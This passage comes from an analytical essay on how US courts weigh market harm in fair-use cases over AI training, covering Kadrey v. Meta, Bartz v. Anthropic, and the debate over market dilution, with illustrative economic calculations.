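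The three AI rulings are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. Bibas had already found that Ross's use was not transformative, so the California judges' rule would not have barred him from counting the licensing fee. Depending on whether the use is transformative, a court can therefore count the same fee in full against one developer and disregard it for another, even if both paid owners the same amount elsewhere.

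The drawback of the rule is that a judge's classification of the training under the first factor also settles the licensing question under the fourth, regardless of evidence about prices. The outcome then depends heavily on a distinction that is unclear in borderline cases. Lawrence Spiwak of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group that filed an amicus brief, would avoid that distinction altogether. He told Jahner that companies already pay for training data, so it is a market in its own right, and an owner can show harm to that market without analysing any output. Music publishers are making a related argument about lyrics in *Concord v. Anthropic*.

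### What an economist would have to estimate

Licensing harm looks easier to measure than the harm under the other two theories. An economist only has to determine whether a market for permissions exists or is likely to develop, and estimate the price, without predicting whether readers will buy AI novels. Under the widespread-conduct test, the economist multiplies that price by the number of developers. If six developers would each pay $500 to use a novel for three years, the author loses $3,000 over that period.

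The price is harder to estimate than that sum implies. A deal is possible only if the most the buyer would pay exceeds the least the seller would accept. Ross would have paid at most roughly what it would cost to do without the headnotes. Suppose that writing each of the 2,243 questions from scratch would have taken a lawyer an extra half-hour at $40 an hour. The headnotes would then have been worth about $45,000 to Ross, plus whatever it saved on finding the answers. Thomson Reuters would have wanted far more than that if it expected the licence to help a rival take Westlaw subscribers. On these invented but plausible figures, no price would be acceptable to both, so the lost fee would be zero and any harm would come from lost subscriptions.

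The example also shows that the economist sometimes has to forecast customers' behaviour. An owner who expects the trained model to compete with its work will include the sales it expects to lose in its minimum price. A novelist who fears a flood of AI fiction would ask for more than one who doesn't, and an economist estimating her reasonable fee has to judge whether she is right. The estimate would be simpler if the buyers were not rivals. If Thomson Reuters sold headnotes to a bank for an internal search tool, for instance, the price would give a court some evidence of the value of the data alone.

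Large collections raise a further problem. Suppose that 100,000 books together add $50 million to the value of a model, an average of $500 a book. Because the model hardly depends on any one book, a developer bargaining with one author could offer close to zero and walk away if she refused. If the authors bargained together, they might get most of the $50 million. Both prices are realistic, and which one a court should use depends on whether it assumes authors would sell individually or through a collective licence like the one in *Texaco*.

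### Reading the signed deals

Since 2023, AI developers have signed many licensing agreements with publishers, news organisations and websites, which copyright owners cite as proof that a market for training data exists. The agreements are weaker evidence of the price of training rights, because most of them cover other things too.

In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a title for a three-year AI training licence, with the publisher keeping the other half of the $5,000 fee. This is about the clearest price for training on a book in the public record. But the offer covered selected older non-fiction, and the data leave out authors who would have held out for more and those whose books no developer wanted.

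In other deals, developers mainly pay for access. Google agreed in early 2024 to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year for a structured, continuous feed of new posts. Many news agreements also let a chatbot display articles in its answers. A developer might pay for a live feed or display rights even if a court had ruled that training on old text needs no license. To estimate the value of permission to train, an economist has to subtract the part of the fee that covers the feed or display rights, which contracts rarely state separately.

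The threat of a lawsuit can push the price of a licence above or below what a book is worth to a developer. Suppose a developer already has a copy of a book and sees a 10 percent chance of having to pay $3,000 for training on it. Leaving legal costs aside, it would pay up to $300 for a licence, even if the book adds only $20 to the value of its model. If it thought the chance was half a percent, it would pay no more than $15, even if the book adds $200. In both cases the price depends on the developer's guess about how courts will rule, so a court that relied on the price would be treating a prediction of its own ruling as evidence.

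Settlements do not clearly show the price of a training licence. When Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio in October 2025, the two companies also announced a licensing agreement, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the money was for past copying and how much was for future use. The settlement in *Bartz*, which *Training on Trial* (2026) describes as among the largest in American copyright history, followed a ruling about pirated copies, so the amount per book is also a poor guide to the price of a licence.

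An economist could better estimate the value of permission to train by looking at training-only licences for works that the developer could already obtain lawfully. Judge Alsup held that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. A developer relying on his ruling needs to pay only for one copy of each book and the scanning. If it pays much more than that for a licence, it is buying something else, such as clean files or protection in case an appeals court rules differently.

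## Kadrey v. Meta: a sales study and four unanswered questions

Judge Chhabria refused to count lost licensing fees, so the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* needed evidence that Llama would reduce their book sales. Only Meta had a study of book sales. Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, although he also wrote that training a model on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in most cases.

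The plaintiffs were mostly well-known fiction writers, including the Pulitzer Prize winners Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer, along with the comedian Sarah Silverman, who had written a memoir. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer pirated books for free. It had earlier discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Judge Chhabria recounts in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that Meta dropped the idea after confirming that one pirated collection already held most of the books on offer from certain publishers.

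### What Llama could reproduce

Experts for both sides tried to make Llama reproduce text from the plaintiffs' books. They used adversarial prompting, which is designed to draw out training text, for instance by giving the model a passage and checking whether it continues in the author's words. Meta's expert, Ungar, could not get any version to produce more than 50 tokens (units of text, roughly words and punctuation marks) from a plaintiff's book. The plaintiffs' expert, Lopes, got 50 tokens in 60 percent of her tests of the version most prone to reproducing text. Fifty words are less than a tenth of one percent of a 90,000-word novel. By comparison, Google's book search would show at most 16 percent of a book.

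This is good evidence against direct substitution, because the two sides' tests agreed and a 50-word excerpt is no replacement for a novel. But it applies to Llama as Meta released it, after removing duplicate texts from the training data and training the models not to repeat copyrighted passages. A less careful developer might get a different result. The plaintiffs cited testimony from a Meta employee who had seen Llama repeat text from a pirated collection. In its reply brief, Meta (2025) cited the same employee's testimony that the rate of repetition was "extremely low".

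Llama would also write in a named author's style on request. Chhabria did not treat this as copying, since copyright does not protect style. If such imitation reduces an author's sales, the harm is market dilution.

### Meta's sales study

Meta's economist, Sinkinson, looked at book sales around the release of Llama 3 in April 2024. According to Chhabria's summary, the release had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books or of other books in Llama's training data, at least shortly afterwards.

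The plaintiffs described the study in more detail when they criticized it in *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). They said that Sinkinson used sales ranks from a single website, not sales figures, and covered only the eight weeks after the release. They also said he admitted in his deposition that Llama 3's impact would not be fully observable in that time. This is an opponent's description, but Meta did not answer these points when it discussed market harm in its reply.

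Sales ranks were a sensible choice for Reimers in the Internet Archive case because they cancel out changes that affect every book, but this is a serious drawback for measuring dilution. If AI-written books took a tenth of the sales of every human-written book, the human-written books would stay in the same order. A human-written book would fall in rank only if an AI-written book outsold it.

The comparison with other books in the training data has a similar problem, because those books were exposed to Llama too and can't show what would have happened without it. Neither Chhabria nor the plaintiffs mention a comparison group from outside the training data. Such a group would have helped measure direct substitution, though not much with dilution.

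Comparing sales just before and just after April 2024 shows the effect of adding one more model to a market that already had several. Readers and would-be authors had been able to use ChatGPT since November 2022, and Meta had released Llama 1 and Llama 2 in 2023. One would expect a result of zero even if AI in general were doing considerable damage.

Eight weeks is also a very short time for this kind of harm to appear. Somebody who began a novel with Llama 3 on the day of its release would still have had to edit it, publish it and find readers. The study could detect only the effects of books that went through all these steps within eight weeks.

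### What the study could have detected

A study may fail to detect a real effect if the effect is small. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical book's sales over eight weeks differ from the previous eight weeks by about 30 percent, up or down, for reasons unrelated to AI. If a study averages thirteen such books, one per plaintiff, the random error in the average is about 8 percent (30 divided by the square root of 13). By the usual statistical standards, a loss would have to be about 23 percent for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The study would detect a 5 percent loss about one time in eleven.

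With 1,300 titles and the same assumptions, the study could reliably detect a smaller loss, a little over 2 percent. But adding titles averages out only the changes in sales that are independent from book to book. A seasonal slump or a busy news month affects all the titles together, so a larger sample doesn't remove its effect. Neither Chhabria nor the plaintiffs reported how large a loss Sinkinson's study could have ruled out, and "no discernible effect" means little without that figure.

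The choice of authors also limits the study. People who buy a Díaz novel usually want his work specifically, so his sales should be among the last to fall. Sales of famous authors' books could stay stable even if writers whom readers pick by genre or price lost heavily.

If readers had been using Llama to get the plaintiffs' books for free, or if its release had caused a sudden collapse in demand, the books' sales ranks might well have moved within weeks. The study is therefore reasonable evidence on direct substitution, though tests of Llama's output had already nearly settled that question. It provides almost no evidence on dilution.

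### The plaintiffs' economist

One economist for the plaintiffs did write about competition from AI books. Spulber (2025), in *Expert Report of Daniel F. Spulber*, relied largely on press reports and statements from writers' groups. He cited knock-off titles on Amazon and science fiction magazines whose editors were receiving masses of AI-written stories. He also cited the European Writers' Council, which had said that at peak times 80 of the top 100 titles in Amazon's Kindle self-publishing programme were AI editions. Spulber argued that such books take readers from human authors and make buyers wary, since nobody can judge a book's quality before paying for it. He also argued that fakes damage the reputation of the authors whose names they carry, and that the number of AI books makes advertising more expensive for everyone.

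He then estimated the size of the loss by analogy. Subscriptions at Chegg, a homework-help company, had been falling since ChatGPT's release. On the programming site Stack Overflow, the number of new questions had been falling by about 10 percent a year before ChatGPT and fell by about 41 percent a year afterwards. A study of the freelance marketplace Upwork had found that writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent. From these cases Spulber took a range of 5 to 30 percent and applied it to publishing:

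| | Base | Loss at 5 percent | Loss at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US publishers, per year | $29.9 billion | $1.5 billion | $9 billion |
| One full-time author, per year | $10,000 | $500 | $3,000 |

The weak step is applying evidence from one market to another. A chatbot can give a student a homework answer or a programmer a line of code, but it can't give a reader a particular novel. The $29.9 billion also includes textbooks and other kinds of publishing, while trade books, the kind the plaintiffs write, made up $18.7 billion. According to Spulber's own report, total revenue fell by only 0.8 percent and the number of books sold by 5.7 percent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

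His figures also rest on the wrong comparison. They describe what happened after chatbots in general arrived, so they compare the market to one with no AI at all, rather than one with AI that wasn't trained on copyrighted books. The evidence about knock-offs may even suggest that training had little effect. If the books flooding Amazon are crude fakes that sell because of a stolen name or title, a model that had never seen a copyrighted book could probably write many of them.

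Meta's lawyers asked Spulber in his deposition whether he knew of any book written with a Meta model. According to Meta, he did not.

The plaintiffs treated all this as a side issue. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or their motion for summary judgment, and their brief called Meta's focus on whether Llama users create competing works "misplaced". On book sales, they mainly argued that Meta should have bought the copies it downloaded. Meta replied that it could have bought second-hand copies, which would have earned the authors nothing. Chhabria thought a few lost sales to AI developers could not decide the case either way.

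### Why Chhabria would count dilution

Chhabria gave dilution much more attention than the plaintiffs had. He started from *Campbell*, in which the Supreme Court said that the only relevant harm is market substitution. He reasoned that if somebody buys an AI-generated romance novel instead of one by a human author, the AI novel has substituted for the human one, whether or not it copies any of that author's sentences.

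Meta argued that competition from works that do not infringe is legitimate. It relied on video game cases in which companies had copied a console maker's code to make compatible products. Chhabria replied that those companies had used only the functional parts of the code, whereas a language model writes better because it has learned from authors' word choice and sentence structure, which copyright protects.

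He also had to explain why dilution had never decided a fair use case before. Typically, one new work competes with one old one, and if the two are only loosely similar, too few sales are lost to matter. A model can produce millions of works with very little effort, so harm that courts could once ignore may become large. Other judges and scholars reject the theory, including Judge Alsup, who had done so two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

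Chhabria thought the right comparison was a world in which developers had trained their models without copyrighted books. He accepted that a model trained only on books whose copyright had expired might still write many competing books. But he found plenty of evidence in the record that training on books makes models more creative and better at long texts, and inferred that such a model would be much worse than one also trained on copyrighted books.

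Both sides made arguments on this point that weakened their own cases. To justify copying whole books under the third fair use factor, Meta had to stress how useful they were. Chhabria noted that this hurt Meta on the fourth factor, because the more useful a book is, the more it helps the model compete. The plaintiffs, trying to show that Meta had no need to pirate anything, wrote that the pirated books had made its models only "marginally better" than some competitors'. If that is true, few of the competing AI-generated books exist because of the copying.

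Chhabria's view of licensing creates a further difficulty. He thought developers would almost certainly pay for books if the law required it. They would then train on the same books, the same flood of AI novels would follow, and the authors' only loss from the unlicensed copying would be the licence fee, which he refused to count. He avoided this result by comparing the actual world with one in which developers do not use the books at all, even though he did not expect that to happen. The comparison can be defended, since he saw the fee as compensation for the harm that the copying would otherwise do, and that harm has to be measured without the fee. But it depends on a view of what copyright should protect, and a judge can't settle that question with sales data.

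### Forecasts by type of work

Chhabria expected dilution to affect some works far more than others.

| Type of work | His forecast | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Famous novelists and classics, such as Agatha Christie or *The Catcher in the Rye* | Little effect | Readers look for that author or book |
| New and lesser-known authors | AI books could crowd them out | Readers may never notice them |
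| Typical romance and spy novels | Sales could fall substantially | Similar AI books would multiply |
| Memoirs and autobiographies | Unclear | People read them because of who wrote them |
| Biographies | Little effect on Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, but some on lesser-known lives of Lyndon Johnson | Caro's book is at the top of many readers' lists |
| News and magazine articles | Large losses | Readers mainly want clear and accurate information, and AI articles may be free |
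| Gardening and similar guides | Large losses | AI models can produce books on the topic |
| Images | Large losses | AI models can produce good ones at will |

He wrote that he based these ideas largely on his general understanding of generative AI, and he cited no sales data for them. They are plausible guesses, and some are testable. Two later studies of AI-written books on Amazon are relevant to several of them.

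He did not qualify the forecasts for news and gardening books to account for readers who only wanted a fact, such as an election result or a planting date. Losing those readers probably doesn't count as harm under the fourth factor, so a large drop in sales of factual works could amount to a much smaller legal harm.

Judge Chhabria's forecasts also worked against the thirteen plaintiffs, who were mostly the sort of author he thought safest. He suggested that writers whose work faces no real competition from AI might lose on fair use even with better evidence. The writers he thought most at risk are harder to study. A first-time novelist has no earlier sales to compare with, and if AI books keep readers from noticing her, her loss is sales that never happened.

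### Four questions for the plaintiffs

Chhabria then asked what the plaintiffs' evidence showed about their own books. He wrote that Spulber's discussion raised more questions than it answered, and listed four of them.

1. Can Llama write the kind of book that is flooding Amazon, or will it soon? He presumed that it could, but a developer might configure a model so that it never produces anything as long as a book.
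2. What are these AI-written books, and do they compete with Silverman's memoir, Matthew Klam's short stories or Rachel Louise Snyder's study of domestic violence?
3. How many sales do the competing books take, from which kinds of author, and will the number grow as models improve?
4. How much worse is the threat to the plaintiffs' books when developers may copy them than when they may not?

The plaintiffs argued that they needed no data because the court could infer harm, as the Second Circuit had done in *Hachette*. Chhabria refused for two reasons. *Campbell* allows the inference only for plain duplication, and he had found Meta's use highly transformative. The inference would also have required many more assumptions. In *Hachette*, a judge had to believe only that some readers would take a free copy of a book instead of paying for it. To find that Llama would harm the plaintiffs' sales,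 Chhabria would have had to assume that Llama in particular can write competing books, that people will use it to do so, that readers will buy those books instead of human-written ones, that the books they give up will include the plaintiffs', and that Llama writes such books meaningfully better because it trained on copyrighted material.

### From five inferences to a number

The five inferences can be turned into a formula for an author's lost sales:

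Lost copies = AI copies sold × diversion ratio × plaintiff's share of the diverted sales × share of AI sales that depend on copyrighted training

| What a judge would have to infer | Term in the formula | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| AI models can write competing books, and people use them to do it | AI copies sold in a year | 100,000 |
| Readers buy these instead of human-written books | Diversion ratio | 0.4 |
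| The books they would have bought include the plaintiff's | Plaintiff's share of the diverted sales | 0.001 |
| The AI books sell partly because of copyrighted training text | Share of AI sales that depend on it | 0.5 |

Of the 100,000 people who buy an AI book, 40,000 would otherwise have bought a human-written one. One in a thousand of those, or 40 people, would have chosen the plaintiff's book. Half of the AI sales would have happened even if developers had trained only on text they were free to use, so the plaintiff loses 20 sales because of the copying. Human authors as a group lose 20,000 sales to the copying, which is half of the 40,000.

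The gap between 20 and 20,000 lost sales matters less than it seems, because both can be the same percentage loss. Suppose the plaintiff sells 10,000 copies a year in a market of 10 million. Her share of the market is then one in a thousand, the same as her share of the diverted sales, so she and the market both lose a small amount, 0.2 percent. For the loss to reach 10 percent with the other terms unchanged, AI books would have to sell 5 million copies a year. One author's percentage rises or falls with how exposed her books are to competition from AI books. If her readers are loyal and her share of the diverted sales is only one in ten thousand, she loses 2 copies, or 0.02 percent. A romance writer with the same sales might have a share of one in a hundred and lose 200 copies, or 2 percent.

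These figures also show why Sinkinson's study could reveal so little about dilution. A loss of 20 copies a year is about 3 copies in eight weeks, out of roughly 1,500, which is too small for any analysis of thirteen authors' sales to detect.

The result is very sensitive to the two terms that are hardest to measure. If the diversion ratio is between 0.1 and 0.6 and the dependent share is between 0.1 and 0.8, the loss for the whole market ranges from 1,000 to 48,000 copies. A survey of people who buy AI books could narrow the first range, but narrowing the second would require an experiment that compares the books people can write using models with different training data.

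The formula counts only AI books that people buy, but Chhabria expected some to be free and others to do harm merely by filling up search results. It also ignores price. If publishers of human-written romances cut their prices to compete, authors may lose income without losing sales. The terms also affect one another, because a model that writes better after training on novels will probably draw more readers away from novels. Using the average diversion ratio for the AI sales that depend on copyrighted training may therefore understate the loss.

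### Whose AI books count

The 100,000 copies in the example came from all the AI models on the market. If only 5 percent came from Llama, counting Meta's model alone would reduce the loss to 1,000 copies for all human authors and one copy for the plaintiff.

Even that may be too high, because if Meta alone had trained without the books, many people would have used another company's model instead. Of the 5,000 Llama-written copies, 2,500 depend on copyrighted training. If other models would have supplied equivalent books for nine-tenths of those, Meta's copying adds only 250 AI copies to the market and costs human authors 100 sales, including a tenth of a sale for the plaintiff. Every developer could make the same argument, and each would avoid liability even though together they had cost authors 20,000 sales. *Campbell* prevents this by requiring courts to consider the effect of "unrestricted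 and widespread conduct" like the defendant's.

Chhabria's reasoning is not entirely consistent. When he asked about the comparison with a world without copying, he referred to developers in general, which fits *Campbell*. But he also asked whether Llama itself could write competing books, and objected that the plaintiffs had shown only that some model could. If the test concerns everybody who does what Meta did, it shouldn't matter much which model wrote the books on Amazon.

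The best defence of his question is that it helps to define the conduct. Training models that can't write books is a different practice from training models that can, and the spread of the first practice would not cause a flood of novels. On that reading, the plaintiffs had to show only that Llama can write a book, which a short demonstration might have settled, and did not have to trace any sales to it.

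### Why Meta won

Meta had the burden of proving fair use, and Chhabria acknowledged that it had not conclusively shown that its copying would cause no future harm. He thought such harm was possible, "even likely". Meta won because it had offered evidence that no harm had occurred, and the plaintiffs, who needed a decisive win on market harm, had answered with what he called speculation. The rule that the defendant wins the fourth factor in that situation comes from a leading treatise on fair use.

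Sinkinson's study may not have been enough to trigger that rule. It covered sales in the weeks after one release, while Chhabria was concerned about a flood of AI-generated works that had hardly begun. In *Campbell*, the defendants' silence about the market for a rap version had prevented summary judgment in their favour, and Meta likewise offered almost nothing on long-run dilution. But Meta had little reason to address dilution, because the plaintiffs had not pleaded it. Chhabria also did not address the plaintiffs' objection that the study used ranks rather than sales, perhaps because correcting the study would still have left them with no evidence of their own.

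Chhabria wrote that any evidence on dilution that a jury could use in the plaintiffs' favour would have sent the fourth factor to trial. A reader survey about AI-written fiction in a plaintiff's genre might have been enough, or a count of AI titles competing with a particular book. The plaintiffs might also have been able to address the question about the counterfactual. According to the *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, Meta had built models without LibGen, one of the pirated collections. An expert could have asked for access to these models, had people write novels with both kinds, and tested which novels readers preferred. This would have been an imperfect measurement, since a model without LibGen may still have trained on other copyrighted books.

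The ruling binds only the thirteen plaintiffs, because the court had not yet considered whether they could represent other authors. Chhabria's remarks on dilution were unnecessary to the result, and no other judge has to follow them.

One claim remained open after June 2025. The plaintiffs said that Meta had passed on copyrighted books when it downloaded them over a file-sharing network, where users can send pieces of a file to others while receiving it. According to them, Meta's own expert calculated that other users could have received data equal to about 30 percent of what Meta had downloaded. This is direct substitution, since the files are whole books that somebody could read, though Meta disputed that the plaintiffs' books were among them. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2025), filed that July, the plaintiffs asked to update their expert's report with newly produced download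 logs and argued that any appeal should wait until it could cover the whole case.

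## Bartz v. Anthropic: does competition from non-infringing works count?

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that competition from AI-written books is legally irrelevant to fair use. Two days later, Judge Chhabria of the same court wrote that such competition could defeat a fair use defence. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* notes that Alsup's order was the first substantive decision on fair use and generative AI. If Alsup is right, a judge can decide whether training on books is fair use without a sales study, survey or forecast, at least when the model doesn't reproduce the books for its users.

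### Three kinds of copying

The plaintiffs were the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022. Starting in 2024, it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, which it scanned and then threw away. It kept the digital copies from both sources in a permanent library and trained its models on selections from it.

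Alsup ruled that training was fair use and called it transformative, "spectacularly so". He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. Building a library of pirated copies was not fair use, and he ordered a trial on the damages.

The authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy or close imitation of their books. Alsup assumed that the underlying models had memorised many books almost word for word, but Anthropic had put filters between the models and the public. He said the case would have been different if the output had infringed. Without a claim of direct substitution, the authors had to rely on lost licensing fees, which he refused to count, and on competition from new works.

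### The schoolchildren

The plaintiffs argued that training would greatly increase the number of competing works, such as other accounts of the events they had written about. Judge Alsup assumed that it would, but wrote that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, the Copyright Act is meant to encourage original works, not to protect authors from competition.

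Alsup treated the pirated library differently. Those copies had displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy", since Anthropic could have bought the books and later did. Anthropic answered that the loss of one sale per book was too small to matter. Alsup applied the widespread-conduct test and replied that the publishing market would collapse if anyone with a research purpose could take books for free.

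Judge Alsup therefore decided market harm for both uses without estimating lost sales. For training, he held that the loss did not count, so its size did not matter. For the pirated library, he thought the loss was obvious. His phrase "copy for copy" is a little too simple as economics, because many of the books Anthropic eventually bought were second-hand and earned their authors nothing. But it is hard to dispute that the piracy reduced demand.

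### The Copyright Office's case for dilution

The Copyright Office had made the main official argument for counting competition from AI works six weeks earlier, in a report on AI training released on 9 May 2025. It labeled the report "pre-publication" but said it expected no substantive changes in the final version, according to Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny* (2025). The day after the release, the Trump administration dismissed the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, according to the law firm Cline Williams's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She has challenged her removal. The report does not bind courts, so its influence depends on whether judges find its reasoning persuasive.

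The Copyright Office conceded that dilution was "uncharted territory". The argument that the Office and its supporters make for counting it as market harm requires four premises.

1. Sales that readers give to a different, non-infringing work can be an effect on the market for the original.
2. The effects of what a model writes are effects of the training that made the writing possible.
3. Machines produce so much, so fast, that the law's tolerance of human imitators does not carry over to them.
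4. One author's share of a loss spread across a whole genre is a harm to her own copyrighted work.

Opponents dispute all four.

### Can a different book be a substitute?

The Copyright Office began with the statute, which refers to the "effect" of the use on the potential market without limiting the kind of effect. That wording can't be enough by itself, because a scathing review also affects the market, and *Campbell* excludes that kind of harm. Both sides accept that the effect has to be substitution, but they disagree about what a reader must be substituting.

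Opponents of the dilution theory answer that harm counts only if the new work replaces the author's protected expression, meaning her particular words, characters and scenes. In the combined copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, Authors Alliance, a non-profit that favours wide access to authors' work, called dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, said that if readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels, Quinn has "no right under copyright law to prevent these competing books" from going on sale. Both quotations come from *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Kang, who writes for Authors Alliance, counts 56 amicus briefs in those cases, at least 44 of which discuss dilution.

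In September 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice took the same side in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). It argued that outputs that copy no protected elements can't cause the relevant kind of harm merely by belonging to the same genre, because nobody can own a genre. The department relied on the *Google* ruling about scanned books, in which the Second Circuit disregarded lost sales connected with "interests that are not protected by the copyright".

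That precedent helps the opponents, but it doesn't quite cover this situation. The reader in *Google* wanted a fact, which no author owns. A reader who picks an AI-written romance over one of Quinn's wants characters, scenes and sentences, which copyright protects, and she gets them from another source. Quinn would have no complaint if that source were a human rival, but a human rival would not have copied her book in order to compete.

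The Justice Department says that outputs matter only if they are substantially similar to the original, but that is the test for whether an output infringes. Nobody claims that the AI romances infringe or disputes that the training copies are exact. A court has to decide which consequences of an exact copy count against the person who made it. On that question, precedent favors those who oppose counting competition from non-infringing works. Authors Alliance told the Copyright Office that it could think of no fair use case with so broad an approach to market harm, and Chhabria acknowledged that no fair use case had been decided on this theory.

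### Training and writing: one use or two?

Fair use applies to a particular "use", so much depends on whether training and output count as one use. The Justice Department argued that they are separate and that Chhabria had "improperly collapsed" them. It said that training shows the public nothing, and that possible market harm from later outputs is not relevant to whether the training was fair. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) added that the songs in question come from third parties who use Claude, and that what third parties do with a tool has no part in the analysis.

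Alsup considered Claude's output because it helped him assess the training, and he found nothing troubling in it. He did not go as far as the government's version, under which output could never count against training. On that version, if a model recited whole novels, each recitation might infringe, but the training would still be fair.

Matthew Sag, the copyright scholar who criticised the trial ruling in *Ross*, mostly supports the government. "Copyright protects expression, not markets from competition," Sag wrote in September 2026. But he found the split between training and output "a little bit too categorical". He imagined a developer who trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and releases it, and the model reliably produces new stories with J. K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He argued that it would be artificial to say the stories reveal nothing about the copying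 behind them. He would analyse the two uses separately but consider the developer's conduct on outputs when judging the training.

Sag's position seems the most defensible of these, and it weakens one objection to dilution without establishing the theory. If infringing output can count against training, a court can't exclude non-infringing output just because it belongs to a different use. The court has to argue separately that competition isn't harm when the output copies no expression.

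### Joan Didion and the question of scale

The Justice Department made an analogy similar to the one about schoolchildren. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the government said, she should have been liable to Hemingway every time she published, because she had trained on his work and then competed with him.

The comparison misses part of Chhabria's argument, which depends on how much harm the copying does. One teenager typing out Hemingway's stories cost him almost nothing. Even if every aspiring writer did the same, he would probably lose little, since they could have learned nearly as much by reading the published book. The harm from copying is the difference between the market with the copying and the market without it. That difference is tiny for human learners, but it could be large for a model, which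 can't learn from a book without a copy.

The Copyright Office had rejected the comparison with human learning before Alsup made it, for two reasons. Learning does not excuse all copying, because a student who wants to read every book in the library still has to borrow or buy them. And people retain only imperfect impressions of what they read, while a developer makes perfect copies and builds a model that can write "at superhuman speed and scale". The first reason doesn't count against Alsup's ruling on training, because he too required Anthropic to pay for its copies. He did not directly answer the second, which does count against it.

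Publishers and creators' groups replied similarly. The Copyright Alliance, in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, called the schoolchildren comparison "confounding". The Association of American Publishers warned of losing "revenues and market visibility to the flood of AI-generated books". Kang reports that unions in the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee, who had predicted that better models would make genre fiction authors more worried about the company "substituting for them on Amazon". The prediction shows that someone at OpenAI foresaw the competition, but it doesn't help estimate how many sales would be lost or how many of those losses would be due to the copying.

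The Copyright Office's real-world example of market harm from AI is weaker than it looks. Prosecutors charged a musician with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs, which left less of the royalty pool for everyone else. But the money came from fake plays, so no real listener had to like the songs, and he could have run much the same fraud with a model trained only on licensed music.

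### Earlier floods

The Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that creators have predicted ruin before. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa denounced the player piano and the gramophone as threats to his livelihood. Film studios fought the home video recorder until the Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984, and a large video rental market followed. Portrait painters feared the camera, which could produce thousands of images in the time a painter needed for one. By the Foundation's account, portrait painting revived, and artists earned new income from photographic reproductions of their paintings.

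These cases are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of collapse, but they are less useful as a guide to AI-written books. The video recorder enlarged the studios' market because people rented tapes of the studios' own films. An AI romance doesn't obviously help Quinn sell anything. The camera is a closer comparison, since photographs competed with paintings, but nobody had to copy paintings to make a camera work, so portrait painters could not have blamed any loss on copying.

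The Foundation cited these examples in arguing that dilution is not a legal harm at all, but whether a new medium enlarged or shrank a market is a question about the size of the harm. The legal argument that copyright does not protect a genre would be just as strong if the camera had ruined every portrait painter.

The Foundation concluded that Congress, rather than the courts, should decide whether AI needs new rules. The Justice Department agreed and called a change of this kind "a policy question". In the same filing, however, it quoted the House report on the fair use statute, which says that Congress did not want to freeze the doctrine, "especially during a period of rapid technological change", and that courts must be free to adapt it case by case. That passage supports a judge who thinks mass production of competing works is new enough to justify a new answer.

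### A collective loss and an individual right

The objection about who suffers the harm may be the hardest for supporters of dilution to answer. The statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", in the singular, and a copyright belongs to one owner, but dilution affects a whole genre. Johan Brandstedt, who wrote to the Copyright Office about the harm to artists, accepted that generative AI affects the market value of individual works "only in rare cases". The Copyright Alliance told the Office that the damage often extends to all of a creator's work, or to a whole market, and that a court should consider it because it weakens the incentive to create.

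In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither party in the OpenAI cases, Sag (2026) describes individual rights as "a poor fit for the speculative collective harms" that people call market dilution. He accepts, however, that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm "in appropriate circumstances". A plausible example is a system that reliably produces novels in the style of one living author and takes her readers. The loss then falls on a particular author, and the Copyright Office also worried about imitations of this kind, even when they copy no protected expression.

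A collective loss is made up of individual ones, so it would be odd to say that the genre has suffered but nobody in it has. *Campbell* already requires judges to consider the combined harm from all similar copying. Under a dilution theory, they would also combine the harm across all the copied works, which goes further but is not absurd.

Authors can lose sales to AI books without having a copyright claim. Suppose two romance novelists each lose 200 copies a year to AI books, but developers copied only the first novelist's books. Only she can sue. If she wins and the developer buys a licence, AI books will keep competing with both novelists, and the second will still get nothing. A remedy for the whole genre, such as a levy that pays all its authors, would fit the harm better, but only Congress could create one.

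### Deciding the law first

Whether competition from non-infringing works counts as market harm is a question of law. A judge who decides that it doesn't count never reaches the factual question of how large the harm is, which requires evidence.

Because Anthropic was asking for summary judgment, Alsup had to accept the authors' version of any disputed fact. He accepted their claim that there would be an explosion of competing works, but his ruling would have been the same whether AI books were going to take 2 percent of human authors' sales or 80 percent.

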